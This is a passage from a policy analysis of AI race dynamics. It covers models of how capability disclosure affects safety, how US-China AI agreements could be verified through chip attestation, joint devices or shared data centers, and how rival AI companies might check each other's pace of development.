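| Both capabilities | Winner's lead in capability / *e* | 42% |

If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the weaker one chooses 0.45. The stronger team wins, with a 40 percent risk of disaster.

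Now suppose each team learns the other's capability. If the stronger team kept its safety at 0.6, the weaker one could win by cutting its own to just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that its rival could not win even by abandoning safety. The risk of disaster then rises to 70 percent.

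But disclosure lowers the risk when one team is far more capable than the other. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, the risk is 25 percent if each team knows only its own capability. If each also knows the other's, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the risk is zero. With these settings, disclosure makes the race safer only if the leader is more than twice as capable as its rival.

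Disclosure raises the risk on average because it leads even two very capable teams to cut corners if they are closely matched. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Disclosure can lower the risk when enmity (*e*) is low and skill matters little (low µ). If *e* and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 67 percent with public capabilities and 78 percent with private ones.

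Complete ignorance is the safest case in the table, but governments can hardly choose it, because it requires them not to know their own capabilities. Inspections move rivals from knowing only their own capabilities toward knowing each other's as well.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance that the state with the higher score wins is

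1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 86 percent when it is 6, and more than 99 percent when it is 20.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, which assumes strong enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a state gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, even against a close rival. They conclude that disclosure is most useful early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and most dangerous near the end of the race.

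Two later models have similar results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that verifying AI research slows a race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that racing is most likely when two states are nearly equal, and that moderate uncertainty about whether either could win makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

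However, a wide gap is not always safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state will hold off using a risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A government that learns it is far behind a bitter enemy may gamble on the risky technology instead of giving up.

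### When rivals can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading AI gets ahead of that research. The firms can avoid this risk if both keep pace with safety research, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other deploys its model.

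If safety research moves half as fast as AI development at full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a three-month lead. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race even if they can see everything their rivals do. When the risk is moderate, restraint can last only if the firms detect secret racing soon enough. When it is high, restraint can last no matter how long detection takes.

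This result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the firms here use knowledge of capabilities to check each other's compliance with an informal rule about how far to advance. *Racing to the Precipice* has no such rule, so its teams use that knowledge only to judge how much safety they must give up to win.

Faster compliance checks can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop racing for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long, racing until disaster can be self-enforcing. Shortening it somewhat may tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, this waiting can rule out an early stop until detection becomes faster still.

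Compliance is also harder to enforce when rivals are nearly equal. In Gan's model of a pause, giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts the time it needs to catch up in secret from 12 months to 4.4. Deterring the follower then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Among the 338 participants analysed, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that result depended on the statistical model. The researchers had not registered either finding as a hypothesis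 in advance, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered. The experiment had no version with hidden progress, so it suggests how people react to a visible rival but not whether secrecy would lead them to choose more safely.

### When a safety warning reveals progress

An AI developer can reveal its progress to rivals without publishing any measure of it, for example by warning that its new model can break into widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger and a rival that then decides whether to speed up.

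In an example with invented numbers, 60 percent of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that it faces an advanced one. If the rival speeds up, this lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 4 and a less advanced one's by 2. Preparing a warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by 0 to 10.

| | Warning is worth 2 to the laboratory | Warning is worth 4 |
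|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 20% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 15% | 30% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25% | 50% |
| Dangerous findings that end in a faster race | 3% | 12% |

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. Doubling the reward for warnings doubles the number of warnings but quadruples how often the race speeds up. An observer who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because the mix of laboratories sending them stays the same.

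Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes speed up the rival, when a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. Adding a confidential channel, which keeps some warnings from the rival, also makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents cannot keep warnings from the rival, because the rival receives them.

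### The missile gap

Ignorance can also drive a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way to their demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only 4. Photographs from the first American spy satellites, which had begun returning film in 1960, did much to correct the error.

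By 1965, however, the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, so nearly all of its buildup came after the correction. Fear of a missile gap helps explain why the buildup began, but accurate information did not stop it. The photographs revealed Soviet capability, but because no agreement limited missiles at the time, they could not show compliance with one, and they gave Washington no assurance of future Soviet restraint.

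Accurate information about a close rival can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American program a higher priority, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use both episodes to illustrate their model. The episodes are limited evidence for it, because they mainly show governments building faster, while the model is about disasters caused by cutting corners on safety.

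Fear of an imaginary lead may be shaping the AI race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If that story becomes widely believed, China may feel compelled to race. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This is some evidence that China is already racing, but a company's ambitions do not show what its government intends.

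### Why a leader may refuse

Daley argues that a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to join even an agreement on advance notice of large training runs. He adds that a country without that expectation would still join only if it valued secrecy less than avoiding a rushed effort to catch up.

The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* sometimes benefits from disclosure. If its capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.3, making both figures public raises its chance of success from 75 to 100 percent. But capabilities in that model are fixed, so a rival that learns it is behind cannot hire more researchers or build more data centers. Ding notes that news of a lead discourages a rival only if the rival cannot catch up. A leader whose rival can still catch up therefore has the most reason to hide its progress.

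Fear of disaster can outweigh this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if the risk is high enough and safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise, it keeps racing to protect its lead.

A country that is behind would usually want to know what the leader is doing, but it may not want to reveal its own weakness in return. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles depended on the United States not knowing how few he had. Reciprocal disclosure can also fail because the leader wants to hide its strength.

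### How much detail restraint requires

If the aim is restraint, inspectors should normally report only whether each side kept to an agreed limit, not how close it came to that limit. The missile gap suggests one exception, since a rough upper bound on a rival's capabilities can correct a dangerous overestimate.

| What the check reports | Example | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No training run used more than 100 units | The other side kept to the limit |
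| An upper bound | The country has fewer than 50 missiles | Fears of a much larger force are wrong |
| An exact figure | The country has 4 missiles | How far ahead or behind it is |

In 1961, an upper bound of 50 would have held for both superpowers. It would have disproved estimates of hundreds of Soviet missiles without showing that the United States was ten times stronger. Khrushchev would still have had to give up his bluff, but he would have revealed much less than under a full count.

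Exchanging exact figures is riskier. It may slow a race between distant rivals but speed up one between close rivals, and governments have to agree to the exchange before they know how close they are.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact figure. If an inspector could keep changing the limit, ten questions would be enough to locate a number between 0 and 1,000 to within about one unit. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Daley calls the broader requirement "filterability", which extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single tool to a whole inspection system.

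Some agreements may limit capability, for example by banning models above an agreed level of skill. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could reveal progress before a model is deployed. To enforce the limit, these evaluators would need to report promptly that a model had exceeded it, but they would not have to publish its scores. A quick yes or no gives the other side time to respond, while a detailed report after deployment may come too late.

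## Who would control the checking equipment in a US-China AI agreement?

Even an inspector who wants only a yes or a no has to rely on equipment that somebody designed, built and maintains. Whoever controls that equipment may be able to read more than the agreed answer, change the answer, or block it. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missile inspections, because American companies and their suppliers make most of the hardware that AI checks would use.

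### Who holds each part

Besides the chips themselves, a check may depend on firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and signing keys (the secret numbers a device uses to sign its records). It may also depend on the cloud companies that rent out chips, satellites, and the people who interpret the results.

| Part | On the American side | On the Chinese side | What its holder could do |
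|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon | Build in a hidden function |
| Manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan, using Dutch and Japanese machines | SMIC, using older machines | Alter chips or stop supplying them |
| Firmware and signing keys | Usually the chip's designer | Usually the chip's designer | Sign a false record, or refuse to sign a true one |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei | See who rents chips and cut off a customer |
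| Satellites | Government satellites, Planet, Vantor | Government satellites, Chang Guang | Withhold pictures |
| Analysis | Intelligence agencies, private groups such as Epoch AI | Intelligence agencies, state institutes | Choose which findings to share |

The United States has a lot of influence over the factories in Taiwan and the companies that equip them, though it owns neither. A bill now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that allied governments would have 150 days to align their export rules with American ones, and that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

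China gets its AI chips from its own factories, licensed imports and smugglers. Early in 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers but excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Newsday. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

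### The H20 dispute

The two governments have already argued over who controls a chip after its sale. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier US export rules. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips end up. In July, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

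On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways into the chip) in the H20 and to supply documents. In its announcement, the regulator mentioned the lawmakers' demand for location tracking and cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. The announcement included no technical findings about the H20 itself.

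Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In August it added that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could also use a backdoor. The statement was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, since some American policymakers had proposed kill switches.

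After the denial, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs". A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe, and that customers could choose not to buy it. News organizations then reported that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause production.

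It is hard to see how Nvidia could have proved that its chip had no hidden function. A chip of this type has about 80 billion transistors, and a buyer can't examine them all. A state faces the same difficulty when it tries to prove that it has no secret weapons.

Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may have been partly industrial policy. Beijing does not seem to have ruled out Nvidia's hardware. At a foreign ministry briefing on November 9, 2026, a journalist cited a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong while the mainland authorities were approving them. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied this and referred the journalist to the responsible authorities (孟, 2026, *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*). If the report is right, Beijing will accept some risk of a backdoor in commercial servers, but it might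 still refuse to let Nvidia's chips certify China's compliance with a treaty.

Chinese officials' more recent remarks have been about export controls in general. Asked on November 12 about a Chinese university that had reportedly obtained Nvidia H200 chips, the spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of an "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). In March, the newspaper had cited an analyst who said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China.

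### The Chip Security Act

The bill is close to passing. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal says Scott's approval was the last one needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

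As drafted, the bill would accept building inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips as evidence of a chip's location. The US chip industry's main association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately said something like "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

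On November 30, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the location and identity of its products. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

These developments support part of Beijing's complaint. They show that Nvidia can track chips and that Congress may soon require tracking, but not that the H20 had a tracking function. They also show how a check can serve a party seeking advantage, since these rules are meant to keep advanced chips from China and give it no information about American AI in return. A mutual agreement could use the same technology to check chip locations, but China would have good reason to ask what else the technology was for.

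### Attestation from the vendor

The quickest way to check chips under an agreement would be to use attestation, the signed records that some chips can already produce. A location check adds a timing test. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 1 millisecond after the message left must have come from within 100 kilometers. Delaying the reply can make a chip appear farther away but not closer.

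This kind of location check can easily distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but it is much less useful for telling whether a chip is in a declared data center or an undeclared one nearby. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites this figure, adds that the method cannot show who is using the chip. Low accuracy is partly an advantage for a host, because the inspector learns the chip's general area but not a location precise enough to target.

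A host could cheat by extracting the chip's key and having a machine near the trusted server sign replies on the chip's behalf while the chip itself ran in another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key extraction as the main security problem.

The company that designed the chip has even more power. If it holds the master keys behind the signatures, it can create a false record that looks genuine. It can also stop recognizing a chip's signature. The chip would still work, but its owner could no longer prove compliance, which under a treaty might be nearly as bad as a shutdown. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can read the program, but they still have to trust the hardware and keys behind it. The tool gives location data to the companies operating the chips and, through audits, to the US regulator. Nvidia has not said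 whether the regulator will get data in other ways.

How useful the result is depends on whose chips are being checked:

| Chips under inspection | Inspector | Who controls the keys | Should the inspector believe the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | United States | An American company | Yes, unless China has extracted the keys |
| Chinese chips in China | United States | A Chinese company | No |
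| American chips in the United States | China | An American company | No |

Vendor attestation can therefore help the United States check China, but not the reverse. Even this advantage is limited, because according to Nvidia, the attestation that Fleet Intelligence uses works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which it isn't allowed to sell to China. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts worldwide.

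*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree. But export controls also push China toward chips whose keys no American company holds. A US government that wanted vendor attestation to work in China would have to let China buy more of the best American chips, which Congress is trying to prevent.

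### Devices made to a joint design

Separate monitoring devices would not depend on the AI chips to report accurately. The network taps described earlier, for example, sit on a data center's cables and record fingerprints of the data passing through. Such a device needs much less computing power than an AI chip provides, so Chinese factories could probably make it as well as Taiwanese ones could. The US and China could then each produce devices from the same published design and examine the other's.

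A tap that only copies traffic cannot stop the data center from working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a more powerful option, a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, control which other chips the chip communicates with, and destroy the chip if a sensor detected tampering. This would give inspectors better evidence about what the chip was doing, but it would also put something close to a kill switch next to every chip, and a false alarm could wreck expensive equipment. In 2025, China objected to the mere possibility of remote shutdown, so it is unlikely to accept such a processor unless it is very sure who can control it.

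A simpler device would limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips working together on a large training run exchange far more data than chips answering questions in text. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry the answers but not the data for a training run shared with other groups. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, but they would need physical access. The limit would also interfere with legitimate work that needs fast links between groups.

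Joint devices still leave the host with an advantage, because the devices sit in its building. The host could try to open one, or send data by a route the device does not cover. It could also unplug the device, though the inspector would notice the gap in the records. The inspector could try to slip an altered device into a shipment to collect more data than agreed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the attached processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it widely would take longer. Simpler devices, such as Amodo's network taps, are still being piloted. The work is difficult partly because nobody has told the engineers what to check. Some tools work for only one kind of claim, and Amodo says it needs companies and governments to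 decide which claims matter most.

### A data center both sides have checked

Traffic fingerprints are of limited use until someone compares them with the real records. The July 2025 Oxford Martin report by Harack and colleagues therefore pairs monitoring hardware with the kind of shared data center described earlier, where computers would repeat a sample of the host's work.

The host would have to trust the chips in the computers as well as let its rival help run the building. Nvidia chips would raise the H20 problem again for China, and Huawei chips would give the United States the same worry.

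A hidden function that copies secrets does little harm if the building has no outside connection, nobody carries out storage devices, and the only information that leaves is a yes or a no. This isolation would not protect against a computer rigged to give the wrong answer. The two sides could guard against that by running each check on both American and Chinese machines. But the results might differ slightly even without tampering, and two sets of hardware would hold the host's secrets instead of one.

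Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources for a shared goal can already be verified. An agreement to build a shared data center would be one example. The two governments could start on it before they agreed on any limit, using public models as test material.

| | Vendor attestation | Joint devices | Shared data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read extra data | The vendor, and its government through audits | Whoever secretly alters the devices | Whoever alters the computers and can get data out of the building |
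| Who could falsify a result | The vendor, or a host that extracts a key | A host that opens a device or sends data around it | Whoever alters the computers, or a host that brings false records |
| Who could stop the checks | The vendor | The host, but visibly | The country where the building is, or a supplier of spare parts |
| How long it would take | Available on some new chips; older ones need replacement or added hardware | Under two years to design and test one version, longer to install it | Several years; about five for a full system |
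| What the weaker side must trust | A foreign company and the laws it obeys | Its own ability to examine the devices | The building's isolation and its supply of chips |

Joint devices give the stronger side the smallest built-in advantage, although some rules would also require the shared data center. A low-tech alternative is for inspectors to count chips and install cameras to detect whether any are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible immediately. It would reveal little about what the chips were computing, but neither country would have to trust the other's signing keys.

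### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

The two sides would also have to decide who submits to checks first, and what the other does in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle this in 1946. On June 14, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, from the uranium mines onward, and would have the right to inspect all other atomic activity. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

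Under the Baruch Plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Baruch gave no date for this. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and plants while the American bombs still existed, without knowing how long they would remain.

Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out controls separately. The Soviets objected that the American plan preserved the US monopoly during the transition. They also objected that the proposed authority, in which America's friends would have a majority, would interfere in Soviet internal affairs.

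The Americans replied that a ban without inspection would be only a promise. Baruch had already said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". President Truman told him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

Each government was right about the danger in the sequence the other proposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed the state of its program and the location of its most important plants to a rival with bombers and atomic weapons. The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two powers never reached an agreement. The Soviet Union tested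 its own bomb in August 1949.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a rapid effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. The precedent is still useful because American and Chinese negotiators could easily have the same argument. If an agreement started with American location checks on chips in China and left Chinese checks on American data centers for later, China would be in the Soviet position of 1946. If China insisted that the United States lift its export controls before any checks began, Americans could object that they were giving up an advantage in return for a promise.

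In 1946 the side that had to accept inspections first had no bomb, whereas the US and China both have advanced AI today. Each therefore has something to inspect and limit from the first day, which makes a simultaneous start more practical.

### Which remedies would help?

Joint design, which Vaynman proposed for inspection software, addresses China's complaint about the H20. It works best for simple devices, because a flaw that neither team recognizes will be in every copy. A team that finds a flaw may also keep quiet about it and use it later. American engineers would probably need government permission to share some of the technology with Chinese colleagues, so Washington would have to allow the project under its export rules.

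Examiners can check whether the finished devices match the design by taking apart a random sample. Suppose a factory delivers 1,000 taps, ten of which it has secretly altered. If examiners take apart 50, they have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one altered tap. With 200, the chance is about 89 percent. A single altered tap would escape a 200-tap test four times in five, but the factory could not control where it went. If the host then chose ten taps at random for its most secret site, the altered one would have about a 1 percent chance of being among them.

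Taking a device apart will not reveal that somebody copied its signing key at the factory, because the device will look normal. To prevent forgery with a copied key, each side could add its own key after the random selection, and a record would be valid only if it carried both signatures. A side that could no longer forge records alone could still block the checks by withholding its signature, so the agreement would need a deadline after which a refusal counted as a violation.

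Neutral custody is hard to arrange. The UN commission in Iraq was formally neutral, but American technicians reportedly hid antennas in its equipment. A shared AI data center in a third country would also need a supply of parts. Martin reports that US rules issued in November 2026 require a license to export advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia, which might otherwise be reasonable sites, as well as to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Unless the agreement guaranteed spare parts, Washington could slowly close the data center by refusing licenses. Storing a large stock of parts there at the start, under both sides' locks, would reduce this risk.

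Equal numbers of inspections would expose more of the program of the country with fewer data centers. If one country had 20 relevant data centers and the other had 100, ten visits each would cover half of the first country's sites and a tenth of the second's. Visiting the same fraction of sites would be fairer, though sites also differ greatly in power use and computing capacity. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's Horinger data center uses about 17 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but has only about 7 percent of its computing capacity. If each country used equipment like that at its site, an equal limit in megawatts would allow the United States more than twice as much computing capacity as China.

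Counting sites could also be misleading if many small ones can train a model together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they can, with little loss of efficiency. A fairer measure would be the share of each country's total computing capacity under inspection, but the two countries would first have to agree on an estimate of each total. China might not want to disclose its total, and the United States might not believe the figure if it did.

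Simultaneous steps address the problem that defeated Baruch and Gromyko. Suppose a country that opened all its data centers would lose 10 units if the other side then backed out. If both countries open a fifth of their sites at a time, on the same days, each risks only about 2 units per step and can stop if the other does. This works less well when the sites are alike, because the first visit may reveal most of what a rival could learn from all of them. The two countries could start with commercial data centers that hold no state secrets, and install devices that only record traffic before considering any that could interrupt it.

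## Would checks between AI companies bring restraint or collusion?

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies jointly published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research, meaning AI development that AI systems carry out themselves.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them withheld their names. The named signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

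The signatories argued that AI research may soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may then need to buy time. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. But the option to do so would be of little use if work on the tools began only after the danger had appeared. The signatories also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that companies want a neutral party to confirm that their rivals are slowing down too.

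Companies could set up checks before governments do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to design these mechanisms voluntarily. In September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). This would be easier for American companies than for rival states in some ways, since the companies answer to the same courts and already buy many of the same chips.

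### What companies could check about each other

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Compute is probably the easiest of these to check, because data centers can record which jobs ran on which chips. The share of research that AI performs is harder to define. If an AI system designs an experiment and a person approves it in ten seconds, an auditor needs a rule for deciding whose work it was.

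A rival's engineer who inspected these records would also see which experiments the company thought worth running, and would then go back to work on a competing model. An outside evaluator has no competing model to improve, so a company can show it much more. The evaluator can report its conclusions without revealing what it saw.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for made-up answers. Paying customers could already use these models, so the tests exposed few secrets, but they also could not show what either company was developing in private.

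Outside evaluators have since gone further. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unedited records of the models' reasoning. Anthropic announced more extensive access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

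| Arrangement | Who looks | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test exchange, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other's public models | Each published its own results |
| METR pilot, early 2026 | METR | Internal models at four companies | A public report that discloses whether redactions mattered |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff | Roughly what an employee can | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
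| OpenAI, November 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | What each evaluator's agreed scope covers | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared the six METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Redactions can protect trade secrets, but they can also hide bad news. METR's pilot report states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether they are missing something important without learning what it is. For its earlier review of Anthropic's safety claims, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions.

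These terms suit a public report on one company's safety but would work less well for a deal between companies, where each needs to know promptly whether the other has broken it. A company that could delay or redact the findings could use the time to get ahead. The four arrangements have given companies experience with access but not yet with mutual restraint, because none of them tests compliance with a limit that companies have agreed on together.

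### A limit based on prediction

Companies that want to pace AI also have to choose what to limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing the next piece of text from four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

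AI companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

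Loss is an attractive measure partly because it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries this acceleration could be an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges it measured loss on a small amount of text.

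A limit on compute could miss such progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations, and would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill also counts later rounds of training, so some of these Claude models might still qualify, but the threshold could miss others that are among the most capable in the world.

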